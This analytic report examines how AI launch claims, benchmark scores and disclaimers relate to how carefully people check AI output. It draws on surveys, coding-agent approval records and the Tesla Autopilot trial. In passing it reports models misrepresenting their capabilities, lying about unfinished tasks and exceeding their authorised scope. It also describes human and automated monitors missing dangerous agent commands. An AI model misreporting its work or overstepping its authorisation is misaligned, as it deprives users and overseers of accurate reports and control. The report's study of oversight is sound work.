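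Anthropic followed on November 9 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents them as models for "the most daunting technical challenges". The first achievements it lists include solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

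Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two sizes. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for "your hardest projects" and the cheaper Sol for "everyday work". Google had already made much the same pitch in October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model "built to solve your hardest problems".

These openings are about what the models can do at their best. Someone who wants a contract summarised needs to know how often the summary will be wrong. The closest figures for GPT-6 Astra are further down its launch page, where OpenAI reports results on tasks that look more like office work:

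| Test | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| OpenAI's own database migration tasks | 63.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work) | 59.3% |
| OpenAI's own design tasks | 50.0% |
| AutomationBench (computer workflows) | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's own data science tasks | 40.9% |

The page doesn't explain how hard OpenAI's own tasks are or what counts as success. A reader who finds this table and concludes that Astra gets most data science work wrong could be as mistaken as one who expects it to get 98% right.

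The page also reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The score probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, because OpenAI writes elsewhere on the page that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do this, and 12.2 is about three times 4.2. Users could easily mistake the score for the share of Astra's statements that are false, but a model that describes its capabilities accurately could still make other errors, such as misquoting contracts.

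Anthropic's claims about Fable 5.2 are closer to what a reviewer worries about. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026), the new model is less likely than several earlier ones to hallucinate, lie about tasks it hasn't completed or omit important information. The article gives no rates for these failures, and a comparison alone isn't enough to decide whether to check the output. A fall in the error rate from 12% to 8% would be an improvement, but the firm whose break-even rate is 5% would still need to check as much as before.

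OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes demonstrations of everyday jobs, such as filling in a US tax form and formatting a legal document. According to a footnote, the clips are edited excerpts. The page gives no success rate for these jobs and no advice on which parts of the results to check.

### Marketing and the small print

In the terms of use that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI told users not to treat output as their only source of truth and required them to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Yet the Astra launch post says that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

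A user can follow both by delegating a task and then reviewing the result, but a full review may use up most of the time that delegating was meant to save. The terms don't help users decide where a shorter review would be enough, because the same duty to review applies to a limerick and a tax return.

Users also can't learn how reliable the current model is from a standing disclaimer that stays the same through several generations of models, whereas launch claims change with every release. A user who learns that a new model is much better, but still sees the old warning, could reasonably conclude that the warning is out of date. This could explain the suppression of skepticism that Blanchard and colleagues propose, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

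Developers can add more specific cautions too late to affect first impressions. According to the Astra launch page, the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer document about the model's safety testing, on September 3. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Few readers of the launch page would have later checked the card's change log.

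That caution is about whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies to any perfect score, including one for correct answers. By the rule Lijo uses for spot checks, a model that passes all 100 tests could still fail up to about 3% of the time, and that limit holds only for tasks like those in the test.

OpenAI has also described a model's limits usefully alongside its successes. In a post about scientific work with GPT-5, an earlier model, it described its case studies as curated illustrations and "not a systematic sample". It warned that the model could invent plausible citations, mechanisms or proofs and miss subtleties of a particular field. Scientists who read this know to open the citations and work through the proofs, though not how often to expect errors.

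### How a true score can mislead

A developer can report every score correctly and still leave readers with too high an opinion of a model, partly because of the choice of tasks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software flaws might have affected Astra's results on ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, covering June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, but readers who stop after the first paragraph of the launch page see only the 100%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

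The choice of tasks also affects comparisons. The same page that calls Astra the world's most intelligent model shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scoring higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure, by 65.7 to 61.2. Sometimes a score leaves out part of a test. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but that Fable's results excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Users will also come across such tasks, which the published score doesn't cover.

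Developers also tend to report results from the best settings. OpenAI notes that each score on the Astra page is the highest the model achieved at any effort level, which determines how much computation it spends on a task. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its programming interface, and cautions that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. The effort level can affect scores. Gangwar reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at the "XHigh" setting, but at "High" it only matched the 45.5% scored by Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

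Extra attempts can make a bigger difference. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded 88.0% of the time on the first try and 99.2% with up to four tries. The failure rate is 12% for a user who takes the first answer and 0.8% for one who can try up to four times and recognise the right answer. A user who can't tell which answer is right gets little of this benefit.

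Unusual settings can raise a model's score fairly. OpenAI ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two changed settings that it says better match real use. In an earlier post, OpenAI said two such changes, which let a model keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long session, had improved GPT-5.6's results on the same benchmark. Restrictive settings can also understate a model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the new ExploitBench tasks because the test limited how many steps it could take, and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

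Users can also misunderstand what a benchmark counts as success. Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks. A tax form with three-quarters of its boxes correct might earn most of the credit in a test, but the taxpayer can't file it. In coding benchmarks, automatic tests can pass code that a human reviewer would send back because it is badly written or lacks its own tests.

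A user who remembers only a benchmark's name could easily mistake a difference between versions of the test for a change in the model. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's score on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1 as 53.3%. In November, Anthropic gave the same model's score on FrontierCode 2.0 as 42.8%. These figures don't show that Astra got worse, because the two companies used different versions of the benchmark and possibly different settings.

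### An average over different kinds of work

Even if a developer avoids all these problems and measures success on real work, a single figure can hide where the errors are. OpenAI's own researchers use AI agents heavily, and in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often those agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

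Success varied even more between kinds of work. From August 1 to October 18, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching the training of new models for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. These rates cover a different period from the 46% and aren't limited to tasks of two to four hours, so 46% is not their average. But they show that an overall rate may tell users little about a particular job.

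A team might give its agents 40 monitoring tasks and 60 serving-code tasks. At OpenAI's rates, about 47 of the 100 would succeed and 53 would fail. If the team has time to review 60 tasks and knows only the overall rate, it might choose them at random and review about 32 of the failures. If it knows the separate rates, it can review all the serving code and so review 45 of them. In both cases, the team spends the same time checking and has no false belief about the average.

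Even the separate rates don't show whether a failure is visible, which a reviewer needs to know. An agent that stops and asks for help has failed to finish without human intervention, but its user knows where to look. If an agent misses a problem while monitoring a training run, there may be no sign that anything is wrong. If most failures on the 79% task leave no sign, it could need more careful checking than the 25% task.

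OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to delegate only the work that agents do well, the success rate could rise even if the agents hadn't improved. An outsider who delegates a different mix of tasks can't expect the same success rate.

The figures changed again in news coverage. Udinmwen (2026) covered the report for TechRadar, a technology news site, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The headline on the page contrasts monitoring with software engineering, but the browser-tab title gives only the 46%. A summary adds that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". OpenAI's 25% was for success without human intervention, so the remaining 75% may include tasks that an agent finished with a little human help.

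### From hard problems to routine ones

People often have to guess how well a model will do their work from what they have heard about how it does other work. Guessing this way is usually safe with human experts. Someone who can prove a new theorem about black holes can almost certainly add up a column of figures, because people learn the easy skill long before the hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people apply the same reasoning to machines. In their experiments, participants treated an AI's success on a task humans find hard, or its failure on one they find easy, as strong evidence about its overall performance. This distorted their beliefs and could lead them to use the AI when they shouldn't, or to avoid it when it would have helped. An announcement that leads with famous unsolved problems encourages this inference. Astra's results suggest that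 this inference can be wrong, since the model scored 97.6% on research-level mathematics but 40.9% on OpenAI's data science tasks.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences on a larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people how a respondent had answered one question and asked whether the respondent would get another right. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, so the researchers could train a model to predict their expectations.

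They then used these predictions to work out which questions people would give to different language models, and how well each model would do on them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose. A cautious person uses an AI only where they are confident it will be right. A capable model's impressive answers can create that confidence in areas where the model is unreliable, while a weaker model's obvious mistakes discourage people from using it.

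This is the closest evidence on how a true statement about a model could lead to missed errors. However, participants saw answers to single questions rather than benchmark scores, and the researchers calculated the consequences instead of observing people at work. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones may make fewer surprising mistakes, in which case the same habits of thought would do less harm.

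### How professionals use the scores

People whose job includes choosing AI systems may not take benchmark scores at face value. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Most used scores to judge which model was better, not to predict how well a model would do a particular job. Academics generally found public benchmarks good enough for tracking research progress. People who worked on products or policy often found them inadequate for important decisions, because the tests had unclear goals or didn't resemble real use.

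If this is typical, benchmark announcements may have more effect on which model an organisation buys than on how carefully its staff check the output. But 19 interviews can't show how common these views are, and everyone interviewed had enough experience of benchmarks to have an opinion about them. The person who checks the output may know only that the organisation chose "the best model".

People have good reason to be skeptical of benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. They found weaknesses in how benchmarks defined that ability, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

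In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the research organisation METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Once a model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, its successor can't show much improvement, so developers need harder tests to advertise progress. The scores they publicise may then come from tasks even less like ordinary work, although models are getting better at that work too.

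This could make announcements misleading in the other direction for routine jobs. A score of 41% on a very demanding test might put off someone whose tasks are much easier. They might check every line of output from a model that rarely makes mistakes on those tasks, or not use it at all.

### Documentation and its readers

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it shouldn't be used. A well-completed card would contain much of what a reviewer needs. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the limitations and evaluation sections were among those they most often left out.

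Most of those models come from small developers or individuals. The largest companies publish system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages and contain a great deal of evidence, but much of it isn't relevant to someone checking a model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has long sections on whether the model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could speed up AI development. These tests matter to governments and security specialists, but they don't help an accountant decide which cells of a spreadsheet to check.

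A system card can also contain capability claims. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 begins by describing the company's "latest and most capable" model and its advances in coding and knowledge work. Readers who consult it to balance the launch post will first see some of the same claims.

Companies also vary widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that every company had become more secretive. Companies disclosed especially little about what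 happens after release, including how people use the models and what effects they have, which is where evidence about errors in ordinary work would come from.

A high transparency score doesn't guarantee that users are better informed, because they also have to read and understand the documents, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models with sparse or missing documentation, and found a moderate association with more downloads. This suggests that some people notice documentation when they choose a model, but it doesn't show that they read the limitations. More downloads could just as easily mean that a detailed card makes a model look trustworthy. Similarly, in Ventura and colleagues' study of their skin-lesion AI, the group that read about its weakness trusted it more.

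No published experiment appears to have shown people a real benchmark announcement and then measured how well they checked the model's output. That such announcements weaken checking is therefore inferred from experiments in which stated accuracy or promotional wording changed what people believed, Vafa and colleagues' work on how people generalise, and the theory of when a false belief should reduce checking. Morabito and colleagues' experiment with landing pages comes closest, but participants had few factual errors to catch.

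OpenAI's figures would make a good test. An experimenter could give programmers monitoring reports and serving code from an agent, with known errors in both. One group would read that the agent succeeds 46% of the time, another would read the separate success rates for the two kinds of work, and a third would read the launch post. If the separate rates help, the second group should spend more time on the serving code and miss fewer errors overall. If the launch post does harm, the third group should miss more errors than either of the others.

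## Surveys and usage records of who checks AI output

Surveys and usage records show how people check AI output in ordinary work, after years in which they could have heard developers' claims about it. Because researchers didn't control which claims each person heard, these sources can't show what effect the claims had. They can show how common weak checking is and what else might cause it.

### How often people say they check

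*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. The figure comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

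That figure includes 24% who said they did so only rarely. Asked how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56% of the same employees said most of the time or always. The two results are compatible, because someone who checks nine outputs in ten can truthfully report both verifying most of the time and having relied on AI without evaluating it.

Surveys of software developers have similar wording problems. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers, surveyed in October 2025, who had used AI at work within the past year. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in showing that developers check too little. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its *Developer Survey 2026*, of which 14,304 included an answer about trust in AI.

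| Survey | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | "Verify the accuracy of AI output before using it" | 56% most of the time or always, 40% rarely or sometimes, 4% never |
| Gillespie and colleagues | "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information" | 42% sometimes or more often, 24% rarely, 34% never |
| Sonar | "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" | 48% completely agree, 27% somewhat agree |
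| Stack Overflow | "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48% chose this from six answers |

Sonar reports that 48% of developers always check their code before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record). But its survey asked how far developers agreed that they always check, not how often they check. A developer who "somewhat agrees" probably means they usually check, and three-quarters of the sample agreed at least somewhat.

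The 48% in Stack Overflow's survey who said they trust AI output that is easy to verify may verify it every time, or may feel safe because they could. The other answers give a clearer picture of where developers limit their trust. Only 6.6% said they trust AI for many tasks including important work decisions, while 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not important decisions, and another 16.3% for low-risk tasks only.

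None of these questions defines a check, so one developer may count skimming the code and another may count running a full set of tests. The answers also don't show which outputs people skip. A person who checks 80% could be skipping the safest fifth or the most dangerous fifth. Gillespie and colleagues add that people may understate careless use even in an anonymous survey. Still, 56% of the employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, although 25% said this was rare.

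### Confidence and critical thinking

Complete trust in AI can't explain most of the weak checking in Sonar's sample. Just 4% of the developers completely agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct, yet 52% did not completely agree that they always check it. At least 48% therefore did not completely agree with either statement. Trust could still matter, because people don't need complete trust to decide that a slow review isn't worth the time.

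Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). The workers described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Those more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

Capability claims could produce this pattern by making people less careful, but Lee and colleagues did not measure exposure to such claims. A worker could become confident because a launch post impressed them or because the tool had done the same job well 50 times. Easy tasks could also produce the pattern without any change in attitude, since people would be confident that AI could do them and would see little need to think hard about them.

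Seldom checking AI output could also keep people confident in it, because they will find few of its mistakes. Workers reported both their own confidence and their own critical thinking, so some of the correlation could come from people who generally describe their work in relaxed terms. Critical thinking is also broader than verification, since a worker might rewrite a prompt three times without ever opening a source.

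### Recording who opens another source

The experiment in *The Decision to Verify* avoided some of these problems by recording what people did. Its 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that gave wrong answers to three of them. They could open any website, each question page had a web-search button, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited.

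Eighty-two participants visited at least one non-AI website for every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited one. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether participants looked elsewhere (p = .922), so their checks did not target its errors. They looked elsewhere more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they often misjudged this and rejected many correct answers as a result.

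Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit a non-AI site (p < .001). By a rough calculation from the statistical estimates, people whose trust was one standard deviation below average visited one on about 72% of questions, compared with about 34% for people one standard deviation above average. This result deserves more weight than the near-zero correlation in Pyae's survey, because the experiment recorded behaviour and measured trust with four questions instead of one.

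However, participants rated their trust after finishing the task. The questions asked about chatbots in general, but someone who had just caught a chatbot giving three wrong answers might well have rated all chatbots lower. Checking could therefore have reduced trust, rather than low trust leading people to check. This makes the size of the relation uncertain, and the experiment does not show where people's trust came from.

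Across all the answers, visiting non-AI websites also did not predict accuracy (p = .663), but consulting a second AI source did (p = .008). The experimenters had chosen questions with confusing or contradictory search results, so this may not apply to simpler facts. Still, it shows that the number of checks can be a poor measure of oversight.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents also leave a record of ordinary work. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can approve each action, or let the agent continue without asking and interrupt it if something looks wrong.

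Anthropic studied how this changes with experience, and gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary, gives the main figures:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions or more) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (about 10 sessions) | 9% |

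Experienced users interrupt more, which they probably would not do if they had simply stopped paying attention. The figures fit a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. However, part of the rise in interruptions may be objections that users would previously have made by refusing permission, since under automatic approval they have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

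The records also cover different people at each level of experience, so users who reach 750 sessions may have been more skilled, or more willing to let the agent run, from the start. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic says the gradual change suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may only have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

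Neither measure shows how much attention people paid. An interruption shows that the user was following at that moment, though they may have interrupted only to add an instruction they had forgotten. A long stretch without an interruption could mean that the user was reading every line or was away. Automatic approval doesn't show whether the user reviewed the finished code later, which may be a better time to look for many kinds of error.

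Approval rates also don't show how carefully people check. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14*, which relays figures from Anthropic. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would have approved the same share.

Anthropic also ran a more informative test, using commands known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax, the human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

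Repetition explains the fall during a session better than the developer's claims about the product do, because those claims presumably stayed the same throughout. Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and it resembles the low-prevalence effect in visual search. But people who reach 50 requests may differ from those who stop sooner, and their tasks may be harder to judge.

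Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicise these results. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it announced that the automated check would replace most permission requests on several of its plans, and said that the check had caught more dangerous commands than manual review. This capability claim implies that people can review fewer actions themselves. If the figures hold in ordinary use, believing it would make people safer, because manual review misses most dangerous commands. The automated check still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and it doesn't check whether the finished program is correct.

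Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, compared with about 3% of individual permission requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through the requests. That is plausible, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, and few people have such preferences about routine steps like listing the files in a folder.

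The change of default will make later records harder to interpret. Before August 2026, users had to choose automatic approval, but users of auto mode may never have changed the setting. The published figures also don't show which announcements users had read. Anthropic could test the effect of its claims by showing a launch message to a random half of the users who receive a new model, then comparing how often the two groups interrupt the model, reject its plans and later undo its changes.

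### Other reasons for weak checking

Good past experience with AI is the most obvious explanation for trust in it, apart from developers' claims. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, people who expected and had seen benefits from AI were more likely to trust it (correlations between 0.42 and 0.57). Frequent chatbot users in *The Decision to Verify* also trusted chatbots more (r = 0.33). The influence could run either way, since people who trust a tool use it more.

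Anthropic's engineers stepped in less often as the agent improved, with the average falling to 3.3 times per session, according to gu-log. They had seen plenty of the agent's mistakes firsthand, so experience is a likelier explanation than marketing. Checking less was also reasonable if the agent had become more reliable.

There is some evidence that time pressure makes people check AI output less. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI. The correlation was 0.31, so differences in strain accounted for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use. A heavy workload may lead people to skip checks, but careless use could also create strain if people later have to fix the mistakes. Nearly half of employees also worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, which may push people to use it for work they have no time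 to review.

Software developers' descriptions of their work suggest that the effort of checking AI output also affects whether people do it. In Sonar's survey, 38% said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less. Of those surveyed, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. A model in which people weigh the effort of checking predicts that they will skip a check that takes long enough, even if they know that errors are common.

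People can also reduce the effort of checking by choosing what to delegate. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who build software with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Familiar code is easier to judge at a glance. Some people who seem to check little may therefore have kept the hard-to-check work for themselves, though the survey had no question about why they divided the work this way.

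Long and fluent answers can raise confidence without any claim from the developer. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Participants judged answers without looking anything up, so the study suggests that length could reduce checking but did not measure whether it does.

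Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary verification, asking people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and others read an AI-written explanation of why the fact was right.

People who saw the paragraphs or the explanations were faster than those who searched the full article. But those who read the explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and were less likely to detect the wrong ones. Those who saw the paragraphs judged about as well as those with the full text. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. Their result still shows that people can spend time apparently checking an answer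 and be misled by what they read.

A chatbot's manner could have a similar influence. In *The Decision to Verify*, half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but gave the same facts as the neutral version. The warm version had no detectable effect on messages to the chatbot (p = .388) or on whether people opened a non-AI site (p = .502), but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030).

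This evidence is modest. Across right and wrong answers combined, the effect on agreement was not statistically significant (p = .077). People with the warm chatbot did not score detectably worse on the questions it got wrong, perhaps because some of those who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer chose another wrong one. If the effect is real, warmth leads people to accept more wrong answers without reducing the number of checks, so a log of website visits would not show it.

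These causes can also work alongside developers' claims. An advertisement might persuade someone to try a tool, a run of good answers might convince them that the advertisement was true, and a deadline might then stop them checking. In a survey that covers only the last step, time pressure will look like the only cause.

### Trust fell as use grew

Developers' claims became more ambitious after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If bigger claims reliably produced more trust, average trust should have risen. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, it fell:

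| Attitude | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |

Software developers showed the same pattern. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). Use rose again in 2025 while trust in the output fell, according to the company's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). In 2025, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, only 3% trusted it highly, and overall trust had dropped from 40% to 29% (Waters, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026).

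In 2026, Stack Overflow announced that trust in AI had jumped from 31% to 87%. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the 2025 results divide developers into those who trust AI and those who distrust it, while most of the 2026 answers attach a condition to trust. The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks or only when they can easily verify the output. Someone who gave the answer about verification in 2026 might have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI, without having changed their mind. Counting only those who trust AI with important decisions gives 7%.

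The people who answer Stack Overflow's survey also change from year to year. Our World in Data notes that they are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Developers who now take most of their questions to a chatbot may be missing from the survey, and they could be among those who trust AI most.

The decline in trust up to 2025 is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which bolder claims make everyone trust AI more and therefore check it less. But claims could still have had an effect. Trust might have fallen further without them, or inflated claims might have caused some of the fall by disappointing people, as expectation violation predicts. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that employees came to trust AI less after encountering hallucinations and other errors.

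Questions about trust in "AI systems" also cover more than accuracy. People in the study trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety, security and effect on society. Someone could become more worried about privacy and job losses while also becoming more confident that a chatbot's summary of a contract was correct, and only that confidence would give them a reason to skip a check.

People used AI more while saying they trusted it less, as did the students who relied on it at 2 a.m. This is evidence against the assumption that stated trust determines behaviour, so a fall in average trust is only weak evidence that people have become more careful.

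These surveys don't show whether checking has increased or decreased, because none reports answers to the same question about verification over several years. The closest figure is an indirect one from Stack Overflow, where 16% of respondents said in 2026 that they were visiting the site more often to check the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than the year before. Respondents may have been checking less or checking somewhere else.

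## Court and regulatory records

Surveys and usage records seldom show which of a developer's claims a person has heard. In a lawsuit, lawyers can ask a person about this under oath, and the other side can challenge the answer. Unlike the other evidence, court records can therefore include sworn testimony in which someone whose mistake caused harm says what they believed about the system they were supposed to supervise.

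People who have caused harm have a reason to blame the product, though, and people suing its maker have a financial reason to do the same. The cases are also unrepresentative, because errors caught in time don't lead to lawsuits and most disputes end before anyone testifies. Many lawsuits over Tesla's driving software were dismissed or settled before trial (Fortune, 2025).

A court or regulator can also find a claim false without asking whether it changed how anyone used the product. Most official actions over AI accuracy claims are of this kind. The Tesla cases come closer to showing whether a claim affected how closely a person supervised the car.

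### What the driver in the Florida crash believed

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

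Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee had to watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) summarises evidence that he knew this. He testified that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs and that staying in control was his job. But he had also thought that if a parked car was in the way, "it would stop and not hit it".

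Singer and Jenness's AutonoDrive group showed much the same combination of knowledge and overconfidence. Drivers can accept full responsibility for supervising a car and still be wrong about when they need to intervene.

The source of McGee's belief is less clear. Before he bought the car, Tesla had released a commercial stating that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in 2017 that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove them. There was no evidence that McGee had come across either statement. He said his beliefs came from looking at information on the car, and that he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands. He therefore probably saw some promotional material, but the order identifies no particular statement that led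 him to expect the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

McGee's experience with the car seems to have mattered too. He described becoming "too comfortable" as he "continued to have good, successful drives", according to courtroom notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025). He had driven that road home from work 30 or 40 times. He could learn from those drives that the car steered well, but he would have learned little about how it handled parked cars unless one had been in his way.

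He spoke most directly about supervision at the trial, where he told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much," according to AP News' *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question* (2025). When the victims' lawyers asked whether he would have taken his eyes off the road and reached for the phone in any other car, he answered, "I don't believe so."

That is sworn testimony that trust in a system made someone supervise it less. But McGee was answering a hypothetical question six years after the crash, and sharing the blame with Tesla may have comforted him. He had less to gain financially because he had already settled with the victims' side. On the night of the crash, he told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking, and he told police that he had been using cruise control. The court's order includes no remark of his from that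 night about expecting the car to stop.

Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims' side, put more weight on what McGee believed. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025), she told the jury that he had made very clear after the accident that he thought the car was his copilot. Before the trial, however, she had conceded that nobody could know whether he would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

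In the three months McGee owned the car, it recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the night of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings.

These alerts warned McGee to pay attention, but not that the car might fail to brake for a parked vehicle. He never read the owner's manual, which was more specific. One of its warnings, that automatic emergency braking "is not designed to avoid a collision", contradicted what he believed.

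### What the jury decided

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% and McGee 67% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The 33% does not measure how much Tesla's advertising contributed. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before trial. For that claim, Florida law requires the people suing to have relied on the false statement themselves, and there was no evidence that Benavides or Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said. The remaining claims were that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

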